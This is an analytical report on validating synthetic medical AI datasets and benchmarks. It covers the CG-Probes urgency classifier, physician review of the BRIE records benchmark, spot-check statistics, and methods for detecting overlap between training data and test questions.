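The right size of the penalty is debatable, since a longer answer may include a warning that the patient needs. But one of the team's experiments shows how easily rubrics can reward length. When the judge scored every criterion separately instead of giving one overall rating, answers grew to about twice the length. The thinking specialist then scored 56.19 on HealthBench Hard, but 3.82 after the length adjustment. With overall ratings, it scored 50.50 before the adjustment and 31.94 after, so the team chose overall ratings. The team gives no length-adjusted scores for the finished thinking version, which had the largest gain.

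The described filter drops a conversation if its full text or first user message repeats an earlier one, which removes repeats within the dialogues but does not address overlap with the tests. The team reports no check for exact or semantic duplicates between the dialogues and HealthBench or any other test set. Starting from Korean exam objectives makes word-for-word copies unlikely, but HealthBench has been public since 2025 and may have been in the training data for Gemma or Kimi-K3. If HealthBench contained a man who blames energy drinks for his racing heart and has the same blood result, the filter would not remove the teacher's dialogue.

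The tests also influenced the training more directly. The team cites results on HealthBench Professional to support the instruction it gave Kimi-K3, and it used scores on both HealthBench tests to choose between overall and separate ratings. A few such decisions probably inflate the results only slightly, but they mean that neither test is fully independent of the training method.

The team also does not describe any clinician review of the dialogues, Kimi-K3's answers or its rubrics, although it credits four clinical advisers. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics could expose some of the errors KMed-31B learned from this material, but only in situations the test covers. Reading all 50,000 example answers would be impractical, but a spot-check of 200, as many cases as Verily's physician read, would have given a rough estimate of how often the model was learning from a mistake.

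## Filling gaps in real patient searches: a Czech cancer centre

KMed-31B's developers took only counts from real conversations, but Řeháček and colleagues kept the patients' own words. For CG-Probes, published in September 2026, they started from 79,658 distinct searches on the website of the Masaryk Memorial Cancer Institute in Czechia, and used language models to write test queries only where real ones were scarce. The test gives useful evidence about medical emergencies, because 28 of the emergency queries are real, but very little about suicidal patients, because almost every query at the highest psychological grade is synthetic. A classifier could score well on those synthetic queries just by recognising how a model writes.

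### What the system grades

CG-Probes is a screening layer that estimates the risk in a query before a patient-facing assistant replies. It uses scales that the authors defined with oncologists. Medical urgency (MU) rates physical danger from MU0 to MU2, with emergencies at MU2. Psychological urgency (PU) rates distress from PU0 to PU2, with suicidal intent at PU2. A third scale rates how sensitive the topic is, but its grades depended so much on coding conventions that the authors did not use it to rank systems.

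For example, "39 fever, chemo last week" should get MU2, because a fever soon after chemotherapy can mean a life-threatening infection. "Why does chemo cause fever" is a request for information, so it should get MU0.

An embedding model turns each query into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar vectors. The method subtracts the average vector of low-risk training queries from the average vector of high-risk ones. The result is a direction from low risk to high risk, and a new query's score is its position along that direction. For medical urgency, a score below −0.043 means MU0, a score above 0.082 means MU2, and anything between them means MU1. A hospital can move these thresholds to reduce missed emergencies or false alarms. The method can process about 30 times as many queries in a given time as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI safety-screening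 model that writes out its reasoning.

### Why the top grades are rare

Only 28 real searches reached MU2 and two reached PU2. This is probably because people use a hospital's search box to look up a department or a drug, and phone someone when they are in danger. Removing repeated searches probably makes emergencies look more common than they are, since a popular search such as "visiting hours" is then counted only once.

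Suicidal messages are rare even where people write at length about themselves. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, a log of 79,658 queries would contain about 40 such queries for training and testing combined.

### From search log to test set

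The researchers used a language model on their own computers to remove personal details from the searches before any outside company's model received them. They then grouped the searches with BERTopic, a program that clusters texts with similar vectors, and used GPT-5.4-mini to filter out irrelevant clusters. They assigned 861 clusters to training and 134 to the test.

Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote training queries from a few examples, in pairs that shared a topic but differed in level of risk. For the test, GPT-5.4 picked real searches from the 134 reserved clusters and graded them, and another model graded them again without seeing the first grades. GPT-5.4 then wrote synthetic queries for the grades that still had too few queries.

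Suppose one reserved cluster is about fever after chemotherapy. It contains many searches like "temperature after chemo normal", but none in which a patient reports an emergency. GPT-5.4 fills the gap with "39.4 and shaking, had chemo monday", inventing the emergency and its wording for a topic taken from real patients' searches.

Blind re-grading can catch careless labels only among the searches that GPT-5.4 picked. If a patient typed "tiny red dots on legs" and GPT-5.4 did not recognise this as a possible sign of dangerously low platelets, the search would not enter the test as an emergency. The 28 real emergencies in the test may therefore be easier to spot than those in the full log.

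### Splitting topics before writing queries

The order of these steps matters because a random split after generation could have put two versions of the same fever case on opposite sides of the split. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) describes a pilot in which eight models were each given the same 600 writing briefs. A random split put versions of 598 briefs on both sides. Keeping all versions of a brief together reduced that number to zero.

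Filtering out similar texts afterwards is less reliable. *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (Boulila, Varone and colleagues, 2026) studied 262,276 Reddit posts, 43% of which were altered copies of others. After a random split, half of the test posts shared an original with a training post. A word-overlap filter flagged 29.1% of the test posts, but 30.0% of those it passed still shared an original with a training post. The copies differed only by swapped synonyms and deleted words, so a language model's freer rewording would probably be harder to catch.

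Such links can greatly inflate a score. Boulila and colleagues cite a study by Hammad and Rababah in which a mental-health classifier scored about 0.96 out of 1. The score fell to 0.67 when the researchers split the original posts before processing them and added extra copies only to the training set.

Splitting by topic prevents this kind of link because Gemini never receives the fever cluster as a seed. But the two sets could still share scenarios. For example, Gemini might write about a fever for a training cluster on lymphoma treatment, and that query could closely match one in the test set.

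BERTopic can also separate searches that mean the same thing but use different words, and it leaves some texts unclustered. In *TriTopic* (2026), a comparison on four collections of news, forum posts and scientific papers, it left 19% of texts unclustered on average, and its clusters varied somewhat with the random starting point. Results may differ for short searches, but in any collection the topic boundaries depend partly on the software.

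### Which queries the oncologists graded

The finished test has 400 queries, 290 real and 110 synthetic. About 65% of the MU2 (emergency) queries and 97% of the PU2 queries are synthetic. Combined with the counts of real queries, these percentages imply about 52 synthetic MU2 queries and 58 synthetic PU2 queries, which would account for all 110.

Two oncologists graded all 110 synthetic queries and 90 of the real ones. Only language models graded the other 200 real queries. Giving priority to the synthetic queries was a sensible use of the oncologists' time, because a synthetic query may fail to express the risk that the generator was told to include. But it means that only nine real queries have an oncologist-confirmed grade of MU2.

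### How a classifier could pass by recognising machine style

When almost every query at one grade is synthetic, the grade and the query's origin are hard to tell apart. The invented example below uses a mix close to that of CG-Probes. Its classifier ignores distress and labels every synthetic query PU2.

| Type of query | Number | Labelled PU2 |
|---|---|---|
| PU2, synthetic | 58 | 58 |
| PU2, real | 2 | 0 |
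| Lower grade, synthetic | 52 | 52 |
| Lower grade, real | 288 | 0 |

This classifier finds 58 of the 60 PU2 queries (97%) and wrongly flags only 15% of the others. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random PU2 query above a random lower-grade one (counting ties as half), is 0.91. Yet it would miss every suicidal patient who typed their own message. Řeháček and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.93 for their PU probe. If they calculated it on a similar mix of queries, that figure alone would not show that the probe detects distress.

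Machine-written queries are often easy to recognise by their style. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), searches from users of a live Danish system had a median length of 5.5 words, and only 21% were well-formed sentences. GPT-3.5's conversational questions had a median of 14 words. When it was prompted to write keywords instead, the median fell to 6, but its queries were less varied in style than the real ones, with 95% in keyword style compared with 40%.

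Models also reuse particular words for particular labels. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, had three models write sentences that followed from a given statement, contradicted it or did neither. They trained classifiers to predict the label without seeing the original statement. The classifiers were right 86–96% of the time on the models' sentences and 72% of the time on sentences written by people. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, and "swimming" almost always appeared in a contradiction. A model that used one stock phrase whenever it wrote as a suicidal patient would give a classifier the same kind of clue.

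This confusion has misled working classifiers. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained detectors on true articles by people and fake articles by people and ChatGPT. One detector caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's fakes but only 78% of the human ones. When the researchers had ChatGPT reword true articles, the detectors often classified them as fake. They had learned to treat machine style as a sign of falsehood because every machine-written article in their training data was fake.

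### What the separate results show

For medical emergencies, Řeháček and colleagues report results on real queries alone. They count an emergency as missed only if the system grades it MU0, since either higher grade should prompt clinical action.

| Real queries | CG-Probes | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies graded by models | Missed 0 of 28 | Missed 8 of 28 |
| Emergencies graded by oncologists | Missed 0 of 9 | Missed 1 of 9 |
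| Harmless queries given a higher grade | 19.5% of 133 | 0% of 133 |

These results are good evidence that the MU probe detects more than machine style, because a style detector would have missed all 28. But the sample is small. Zero misses in 28 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 12%, and zero in nine with a rate of up to about a third. If the 19.5% false alarm rate held across the whole log, the probe would also escalate more than 15,000 harmless searches to catch a small number of emergencies.

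Nothing similar can be done for PU2, because two real queries are too few to give a meaningful miss rate. The authors acknowledge that performance on real high-risk queries is least certain at this grade.

The paper does offer some indirect evidence that the probes respond to risk. One experiment compared the effect of changing a query's urgency but not its topic to the effect of paraphrasing it at the same urgency. Changing the urgency moved the MU score 3.7 times as far as paraphrasing did, and the PU score 6.2 times as far. If a model wrote both kinds of variant, a probe that detected only machine style should have reacted about equally to both. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the probes detect more than style, but they could still be responding to stock phrases that the generator uses only for high-risk patients.

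Another check helps less with this problem. Randomly shuffling the training grades reduced the probes' performance to chance, which shows that the probes had learned something connected with the grades. But shuffling also breaks any connection between grade and origin, so a style detector would have fallen to chance as well.

Gemini wrote the training queries and GPT-5.4 wrote the synthetic test queries. This offers some protection, since learning a habit peculiar to Gemini would not help a system on GPT-5.4's text. But models share many habits. Proebsting and Poliak found that classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on human ones.

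### A control that would settle it

The simplest control is to have GPT-5.4 write PU0 queries too, on the same topics and with the same instructions as its PU2 queries. The counts suggest that about 52 of the synthetic queries already in the test describe physical emergencies and have a low PU grade, but a classifier could tell these from the PU2 queries by their symptoms. A calm synthetic query about a cancer prognosis is a better comparison for a suicidal one on the same topic. If 58 such calm queries were added to the invented test, the style detector would wrongly label them all PU2, while a probe that responds to distress would give them low scores.

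Developers can do the same with real queries by having the generator reword harmless searches and checking whether the reworded versions score higher. Su and colleagues used this idea as a test, and also reduced their detectors' bias by adding reworded true articles to the training data.

Training data needs the same balance. The probe's risk direction is the difference between the average vectors of the high-risk and low-risk training queries. Suppose machine authorship shifts a query's vector by a fixed amount, and 80% of the high-risk queries are synthetic but only 30% of the low-risk ones are. The risk direction then includes half of that shift. With equal shares of synthetic queries, the shift cancels out.

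Researchers can build in this balance from the start. Bommarito gave 15 models the same briefs for documents with assigned subjects, so that no model wrote mainly about one subject. The association between model and subject was 0.016, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). In the invented table above, the association between a query's origin and a grade of PU2 is 0.65.

A balanced test could show that a probe recognises distress in GPT-5.4's writing, but testing whether it recognises distress in patients' writing would still require real examples. Those will take a long time to collect. At the rate OpenAI reports, finding 100 would mean searching about 200,000 messages.

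## Clinicians check the questions: a hospital-records benchmark

In the Czech test, oncologists graded half of the 400 queries. Cahoon and colleagues at Stanford had two physicians check every entry in BRIE, a test of how well AI systems answer doctors' questions about a patient's medical record. A language model wrote all the questions and reference answers. In results published in September 2026, the physicians judged 83.7% of the questions clinically relevant and 92.0% of the answers consistent with the record. But they often disagreed about whether an answer was acceptable, and an answer stays in BRIE if either of them accepted it.

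### From a patient's notes to ten questions

BRIE simulates the situation of a doctor who is admitting a patient and has little time to read old notes. The team sampled 75 adults who each had at least 100 notes from before their latest admission. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each patient's notes into a list of single dated facts and removed repeats, which are common because doctors copy old text into new notes.

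Gemini then received this list and the admission note, which records why the patient came in and what the admitting doctor considered relevant. It used the admission note to decide what a doctor would want to know, but could take answers only from the earlier facts. For each question, it wrote a reference answer and copied the supporting facts. It drafted 15 questions per patient, and a filtering step kept 10.

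Suppose the bus driver with the head injury is admitted, and a scan shows bleeding in his brain. "Which blood thinner does he take, and what for?" is a fair question because his older notes contain the answer. "Was he on apixaban before the bleed on today's scan?" is unfair because it mentions the scan result, which appears only in the admission note. BRIE's reviewers call this leakage, meaning that the question includes information about the current visit that could not have been in the earlier notes. The systems under test see only those earlier notes, so a leaked finding would give them a clue they could not have found by searching.

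### What fifteen physicians found

Fifteen physicians reviewed the 750 entries, an average of about 100 reviews each. They had the patient's whole chart open and applied 14 criteria to the question, the answer and the supporting facts. The team excluded 75 entries with incomplete reviews. These are the main results for the other 675.

| Criterion | Entries that passed (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Question is clinically relevant | 83.7% (80.9–86.3%) |
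| Question is consistent with the chart | 97.8% (96.6–98.8%) |
| Question has realistic phrasing | 73.3% (70.1–76.6%) |
| Answer is consistent with the chart | 92.0% (90.2–94.2%) |
| Answer is complete | 89.8% (87.4–92.0%) |
| Answer contains nothing irrelevant | 94.2% (92.4–95.9%) |
| Listed facts support the answer | 88.0% (85.6–90.5%) |

Gemini's questions seldom contradicted the chart. More common problems were questions about things a doctor would not need to know and wording a doctor would not use. Gemini did poorly on phrasing, considering that it was instructed to rewrite each question as a clinician would naturally ask it. Reviewers could suggest better wording, and unnatural phrasing alone did not disqualify a question.

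The intervals are probably too narrow. Their width is about right for 675 unrelated questions, but there are up to ten questions about each patient. If Gemini misread one patient's history, several questions could be wrong together. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between questions about the same patient, the intervals would be about 1.4 times as wide, and the one for relevance would run from about 80% to 88%.

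### Which entries the team dropped

A third physician settled disagreements about relevance and phrasing. The team then removed 15 entries whose questions were inconsistent with the chart, 110 whose questions were not relevant and 42 whose answers neither reviewer had accepted, which left 508. Requiring both reviewers to accept each answer would have left only 308, because one or the other had objected to 39% of the answers in the finished test.

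The two reviewers disagreed most often about whether the answer was complete (116 entries), followed by whether it was consistent with the chart (41) and whether it was relevant (32). The share of answers that both reviewers considered complete was therefore at most 82.8%, so the 89.8% in the table cannot be that share.

The researchers re-examined a random 50 of the disputed entries and concluded that most of the disagreements reflected preferences about detail and were unlikely to affect a patient's care. This is plausible given another of their experiments, in which they generated alternative readings of 100 BRIE questions and four physicians found at least one additional valid reading for 87 of them. For instance, one doctor asking about a patient's urinary infections might want only the latest infection and the antibiotic that worked, while another might want the full history.

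Scores depend on which reading of a question is used for marking. When the researchers marked each response against whichever valid answer matched it best, the share of reference facts that systems found rose by 0.12 on average. Some increase is inevitable when a system gets the best of several marks, but the ranking also changed, with one version of the Kimi model moving from tenth place to fourth.

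Still, a sample of 50 disagreements is too small to rule out some serious errors. Even if all 50 had been harmless, up to 5.8% of all the disagreements could have mattered, or about 12 of the 200 disputed answers in BRIE.

Keeping any answer that one reviewer accepts is lenient. If two physicians each independently notice a dangerous error 70% of the time, dropping an answer only when both object would catch 49% of such errors, while dropping it when either objects would catch 91%. But the stricter rule would discard many good answers over matters of taste. A sensible compromise is to ask reviewers whether their objection concerns patient safety, and to let a single safety objection remove the entry or send it to a third physician.

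### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers who accept almost everything will usually agree, even if neither reads carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the agreement the reviewers reached with the agreement they would reach by chance if each accepted the same share of items as before, but picked them at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

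A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The first two rows below are invented. The third uses the 550 BRIE questions that passed the checks for relevance and consistency.

| Items | Both accept | One accepts | Neither accepts | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 queries, mostly good | 88 | 10 | 2 | 90% | 0.23 |
| 100 queries, half of them good | 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 |
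| 550 BRIE answers | 308 | 200 | 42 | 64% | 0.05 |

In the first row, each reviewer accepts 93 of the 100 queries. By chance, they would both accept 86.5% and both reject 0.5%, for a total agreement of 87%. They actually agree on 90%, which is 3 of the 13 percentage points available above chance, so kappa is 0.23. The reviewers in the second row agree just as often, but their kappa is much higher because chance would produce only 50% agreement.

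Kappa is therefore hard to interpret when nearly every item is good, and developers should publish the counts with it. This effect does not explain the BRIE result, where raw agreement was low too. If the two reviewers objected equally often, each accepted 74% of the answers. Chance alone would then produce 62% agreement, and they reached 64%, so one physician's acceptance of an answer barely predicted the other's.

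The physicians probably disagreed because "Is anything missing?" is hard to answer consistently when nobody has specified how much detail the answer needs, not because they were careless. Agreement was better on narrower tasks. Kappa was 0.61 when two annotators judged whether each reference fact appeared in a system's response, and 0.29 when two physicians chose the more relevant of two responses. A developer who wants consistent reviews should therefore list the facts that an answer must include and have physicians judge each one.

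### Using the same generator on new notes

The physicians were validating the generator as well as the 508 finished questions. Because hospital records change over time and models may eventually train on a published test, Cahoon and colleagues want to replace old questions with new ones generated from recent notes, without another full review.

For this purpose, the pass rates before filtering matter more than the quality of the finished test, because nobody will remove the bad entries from the next batch. The team dropped 167 of the 675 fully reviewed entries. At that rate, the physicians would drop about a quarter of any new set of questions.

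The researchers generated such a set from the records of 100 patients admitted in 2026. Instead of having clinicians review it, they compared how well one model, Qwen 3.5 27B, did on each version of the test. The model found 73% of the reference facts on both the finished BRIE and the version before filtering, and 70% on the new questions.

These scores suggest that the new questions are about as difficult as the old ones, but are little help in judging whether they are as good. Qwen scored the same with or without the 167 entries that were filtered out based on the physicians' judgments, so its score cannot show whether the new set has more of the flaws found in those entries.

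The original review also covers only one combination of model, instructions and hospital. A newer version of Gemini might write better questions or make different mistakes, and another hospital's notes might be harder to turn into facts. A small spot-check could test whether the original results still hold. If physicians read 100 of the new questions and found 84 relevant, the 95% interval would be about 76% to 90%, which would rule out a fall to 65% but not a fall to 80%.

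### Cheaper reviews

Other medical teams have used less physician time in different ways. In *EHRNote-ChatQA*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2026) used one reviewer per item instead of two for a test made up of sets of linked multiple-choice questions about patients' discharge summaries. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a spot-check of a test for medical guardrails, which are models that label another system's response safe or unsafe. In *Fully Open Meditron*, Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) sampled only a few outputs from each instruction template they used to generate training data.

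| Source | Reviewers | What they read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cahoon and colleagues | 15 physicians | All 750 entries, two reviewers each | 508 kept |
| Kim and colleagues | 11 physicians and a nurse | All 1,000 question sets, one reviewer each | 967 kept, some after edits |
| *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* | Licensed physicians | 500 labels in each of three domains | 98.6%, 96.0% and 99.2% correct |
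| Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues | 4 physicians | 3 question–answer pairs per template | Four changes to the pipeline |

The first two teams both used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write questions from hospital notes, but one dropped a quarter of its fully reviewed entries, while Kim and colleagues removed only 33 of 1,000 sets. Part of the gap may reflect better generation, since Kim and colleagues gave Gemini 80 example sequences designed with clinicians. But their reviewers could also repair a faulty question instead of rejecting it, and there was no second reviewer to disagree. Rejection rates therefore depend heavily on how the questions are reviewed, and are a fair way to compare generators only when the reviews were alike.

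Having someone read every item does not guarantee careful reading either. For *EHRNote-ChatQA*, 12 people reviewed 16,072 questions and answers in three weeks, or about 90 per person per working day. For *SafeMed-R1* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026), 160 physicians reviewed 362,130 candidate training items in two months. Nearly half of the physicians were in their first or second year of residency. Two clinicians had to approve each of the 311,088 items retained, so the average physician gave about 3,900 approvals.

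The scores from that review varied little. On a scale from 0 to 2, reviewers gave 94.2% of items a 1 for reasoning structure and 96.4% a 2 for clinical value. The items may have been that similar, or busy reviewers may have given the same scores out of habit.

Planting known errors would help distinguish these explanations. The invented hospital could give 50 queries the wrong urgency labels and mix them in with the rest. If its physicians caught 40 of the 50, they would be detecting about 80% of errors. If they also found 16 genuine errors in the same review, that would suggest there were about 20 genuine errors in total, provided that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones.

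### How much a spot-check can show

If a share e of all queries is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen queries are all sound is (1 − e)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for e gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest error rate reasonably compatible with a sample with no faulty queries.

| Random items read, no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
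| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For samples of 30 or more, 3 divided by n is a good approximation.

A template can therefore produce three clean examples even if most of its questions are faulty. But the physicians working on *Fully Open Meditron* were trying to improve the instructions before the team generated data at scale, and a small sample can be enough for that. A fault that affects half of a template's output will appear in at least one of three examples 87.5% of the time, while one that affects 5% will appear only 14% of the time.

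The faults the physicians found were widespread. The generator, GPT-OSS-120B, had treated some therapies as outdated although they are still standard care where resources are limited. The physicians also asked for cases to include the course of the disease and the patient's location, to make them epidemiologically realistic. They allowed misleading details in the questions but required strictly evidence-based answers, and they excluded weak sources and wording that was too specific to the US. Reviewing a fresh sample after these changes would have shown whether they worked, and might have revealed new problems.

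When a sample does contain errors, the Wilson interval gives the range of plausible true rates. It includes every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from that true rate. In MedGuard's safety domain, 493 of 500 labels (98.6%) were correct, which gives an interval for accuracy of about 97.1% to 99.3%. The domain has 10,248 records, so between 70 and 290 labels are probably wrong.

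The same sample size was much more informative in the ethics domain because the physicians read all but 32 of its 532 records. They found 4 errors. Even if 2 of the 32 unread labels were also wrong, accuracy would be 98.9%.

The compliance domain, which includes professional rules and data handling, had the least accurate labels, at 96.0%. Yet one version of MedGuard scored 99.8 out of 100 on one of the domain's three tests. If the wrong labels were spread evenly, even a perfect guardrail would score only about 96 on that test. The errors may be concentrated in the other two tests, which readers could check if label accuracy were reported for each test.

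### Sampling dangerous queries separately

A random sample mostly contains common queries, while the errors that matter most may be in rare ones. Suppose 200 of the invented hospital's 10,000 training queries come from patients who are having a heart attack and think it is indigestion. A random spot-check of 300 queries would include about 6 of them. If all 6 were correct, the upper bound on the error rate among the 200 would still be 39%.

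A stratified sample solves this by drawing a fixed number from each group. With the same amount of work, the hospital could read 150 of the heart-attack queries and 150 of the others. If it found no errors among the 150 heart-attack queries, the upper bound on their error rate would be 2% or lower.

The hospital then has to weight the overall error rate, as it would for a test with extra emergencies. If the physicians found 9 errors among the heart-attack queries (6%) and 3 among the others (2%), the estimate for the full set would be about 2.1%, not the 4% in the pooled sample. The hospital should also report the 6%, because that error rate is the reason to fix the generator.

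MedGuard's developers stratified by domain. A single random sample of 1,500 from the whole test would have included only about 55 ethics items.

To stratify queries, a hospital must know which ones are dangerous before anyone reviews them. The planned urgency level is a good start, but a dangerous query that the generator labelled harmless will be in the wrong group. The hospital therefore still needs a reasonable sample from the large group labelled harmless, and it can add queries on which an LLM judge disagreed with the planned label.

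### Checking the query, the label and the answer

Kim and colleagues recorded corrections to each part of an entry separately, which shows where the errors were, as a single verdict on the entry would not. In the sets they kept, reviewers revised 1.6% of the questions about a patient's care, 1.3% of the correct answers, and 5.3% of the answers that identify which sections of the notes contain the evidence. Gemini's output needed correction about four times as often on the source of a fact as on the fact itself, so a developer could concentrate the next review on the sources.

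An entry can also be right in one part and wrong in another. The bus driver's message might sound natural and have the correct label, "emergency", while the reference answer wrongly allows ibuprofen. In the draft that left out his blood thinner, the message sounded natural but didn't justify the label.

The three parts also need different review conditions. A physician judging whether a query is realistic should not see the label, because knowing that a case is an emergency makes a vague message seem clearer than it is. To check the label, the physician should choose an urgency level before seeing the intended one, as Verily's panel did. A reviewer should check the reference answer against a guideline or the patient's chart.

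In *EHRNote-ChatQA*, reviewers saw the correct option already marked as they read the notes. This is much faster than having them answer every question themselves, but it may have made them more likely to agree with the marked option, so the 1.3% may understate the real error rate. Having reviewers answer 200 random questions without the marking would help estimate any understatement.

The MedGuard physicians checked only the safe or unsafe labels, while models checked the written explanations in the guardrail's prescription training data. The high label accuracy is therefore not evidence that those explanations are medically sound.

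### What a reviewer cannot see one item at a time

Checking each question for faults does not reveal missing topics. BRIE excludes children, many admissions for planned surgery, and patients with fewer than 100 notes. Even if all its questions were excellent, BRIE would not test how a system handles a child's record.

The opposite problem, too much of one topic, is just as hard to notice. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had a language model classify their whole corpus by specialty, severity and patient group. Cardiology accounted for 3.7% of the original exam-style questions but 32.7% of the synthetic ones. The team had wanted more serious cases, and routine ones fell from 45.6% to 11.7%. A physician who read three good cardiology questions would have no reason to suspect that about a third of the set was cardiology. Comparing the finished set with the original plan, category by category,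 would show the imbalance, and it takes little work and needs no physician.

Reading a single query also can't reveal a uniform style, which becomes noticeable only when, for example, 400 patients all write "I've been experiencing" and sound like one writer. A physician's opinion that a query sounds realistic is limited evidence, since experts cannot always tell simulated patients from real ones.

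The style of the reference answers can also affect scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote BRIE's reference answers and was also one of the nine models tested. When each model was given as many recent notes as it could read, 64% of the facts in Gemini's responses matched the reference, the highest share of any model. Claude Opus 4.7 included more of the reference facts, but only 43% of what it wrote matched the reference. Gemini may be more concise, or the reference answers may contain the amount of detail that Gemini tends to include. Reading the answers individually would not show which explanation is right.

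Reviewers also cannot tell whether a model has already trained on a question. Checking this requires searching the training data, and MedGuard's developers acknowledge that no full audit of this kind exists for their test. BRIE's questions from 2026 admissions offer some protection, because a model whose training data was collected earlier cannot have seen them.

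## Finding overlap between training and test questions: the Olmo 3 search

Most developers who search their training data for test questions look only for shared wording. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) measured how many duplicates this misses in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. No standard method removed more than 6.5% of the confirmed semantic duplicates of test questions.

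Decontamination means finding and removing both exact duplicates, which contain a test item word for word apart from formatting, and semantic duplicates, which pose the same task in different words.

For example, the invented hospital's test includes the query "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?", and its training set includes "Is it safe to use Advil while on lisinopril?" Advil is a brand of ibuprofen, and lisinopril is a common blood pressure drug. An assistant that has learned to answer one query is well prepared for the other, even though the two share no words.

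### Methods that compare wording

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. To check for shared n-grams, a program puts all text into lower case, strips the punctuation and lists every n-gram in the test. It then looks up each n-gram from the training data in that list. GPT-3's developers treated any shared 13-gram as contamination, according to Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*.

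The ibuprofen and Advil queries have nine words each, so a check for shared 13-word runs would miss even an exact copy. With n = 8, each query contains two runs, so the check would catch an exact copy but not the reworded version.

Shorter runs also cause more false matches. Longer runs can also match by accident, as when two unrelated multiple-choice questions offer the same options, such as "True, True" and "False, False". The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a list of common 13-grams to ignore. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), the program takes about 20 evenly spaced 8-word phrases from each test item and drops a training sample only if it contains at least half of them.

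Matching character strings works in the same way. GPT-4's developers looked for shared strings of 50 characters. The Advil query has only 44 characters, so it cannot contain such a string. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) scores each test item by the share of its 50-character strings that appear anywhere in the training data. An item counts as clean below 20%, suspicious from 20% to just under 80%, and dirty at 80% or above.

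Any kind of exact matching can miss a copied test question if a word has been changed. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search that tolerates substituted, inserted and deleted words. It flagged 36 test items as contaminated that exact search had marked as clean. One was a physics question about direct and alternating current, which appeared on a web page alongside its answer, with only one small word missing from the question.

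Jaccard similarity measures how much two texts overlap as a whole. The program turns each text into a set of short runs, called shingles, and calculates:

J = (number of shingles in both sets) / (number of shingles in either set)

If the hospital's training set contained "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure pills?", that question would share four of its five 5-word shingles with the test query. The two questions have six different shingles between them, so J is 4/6, or 0.67. If the training question instead differed from the test query only in using "alongside" for "with", every shingle would contain the changed word and J would be 0. Jaccard similarity on 5-word shingles is therefore unreliable for short queries, even when they are almost identical.

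Comparing every pair is slow. The hospital's 10,000 training queries and 1,000 test queries make 10 million pairs, and a general-purpose training set makes many more. MinHash estimates J faster. A hash function assigns each shingle an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. Each of the two texts' combined shingles is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the texts' minimums match only if that shingle is in both, so the chance of a match is J. With 128 hash functions, the share of matching minimums is usually within 0.07 of the true J when J is 0.8.

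The program then divides each text's 128 numbers into 16 bands of 8, and compares only texts that match on all 8 numbers in at least one band. The chance that a pair is compared is 1 − (1 − J^8)^16, which is about 95% at J = 0.8 and 1% at J = 0.4. This avoids nearly all the comparisons, but MinHash only estimates Jaccard similarity, so it also misses the Advil query. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical setup for biomedical text, which applies a 13-gram filter against the tests and then uses MinHash with a cut-off of 0.8 to remove near-copies within the training data.

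A looser measure suits short queries better. *NurseLLM* (2025) compares model-written nursing questions with two test sets using ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The "alongside" version would score 0.89, well above the project's cut-off of 0.5, but the Advil query would still score 0.

### Methods that compare meaning

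An embedding model, like the one behind the Czech cancer centre's risk probes, turns each query into a vector. The program compares two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the vectors' lengths. A value near 1 means the embedding model places the texts close together. The model would probably place the ibuprofen and Advil queries fairly close, because it has learned from other text that the drug names are related. But it might place "Can I take ibuprofen with my asthma inhaler?", which has a different answer, even closer to the test query.

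*Med42* (2024) describes the same problem in a real project. It flagged any medical training item whose cosine similarity to a test item was above 0.8. Many of the flagged pairs were questions about similar diseases, and some were long case descriptions that shared most of their words but ended in different questions.

An LLM judge can separate such pairs, but running it on all 10 million would be expensive, so Yang and colleagues combined the two methods. Their program finds the k training items with the highest cosine similarity to each test item, and a strong model then checks whether each one is a rewording of that test item. With k = 10, the hospital would need 10,000 judgments.

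Yang and colleagues compared the methods on 100 reworded and 100 random pairs of exam questions. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most duplicates and raises few false alarms. The 10-gram check scored 0 on reworded questions in all three subjects. One embedding model scored between 0.81 and 0.99 on English rewordings, but at most 0.18 on Chinese translations. The LLM judge scored at least 0.94 on both. A random pair is easier to reject than the closest non-duplicate in a large training set, so the judge would probably do somewhat worse in practice.

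| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Ibuprofen and Advil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-grams | Long copied passages | Short queries, rewordings | Missed |
| 50-character strings | Copied sentences | Short queries, rewordings | Missed |
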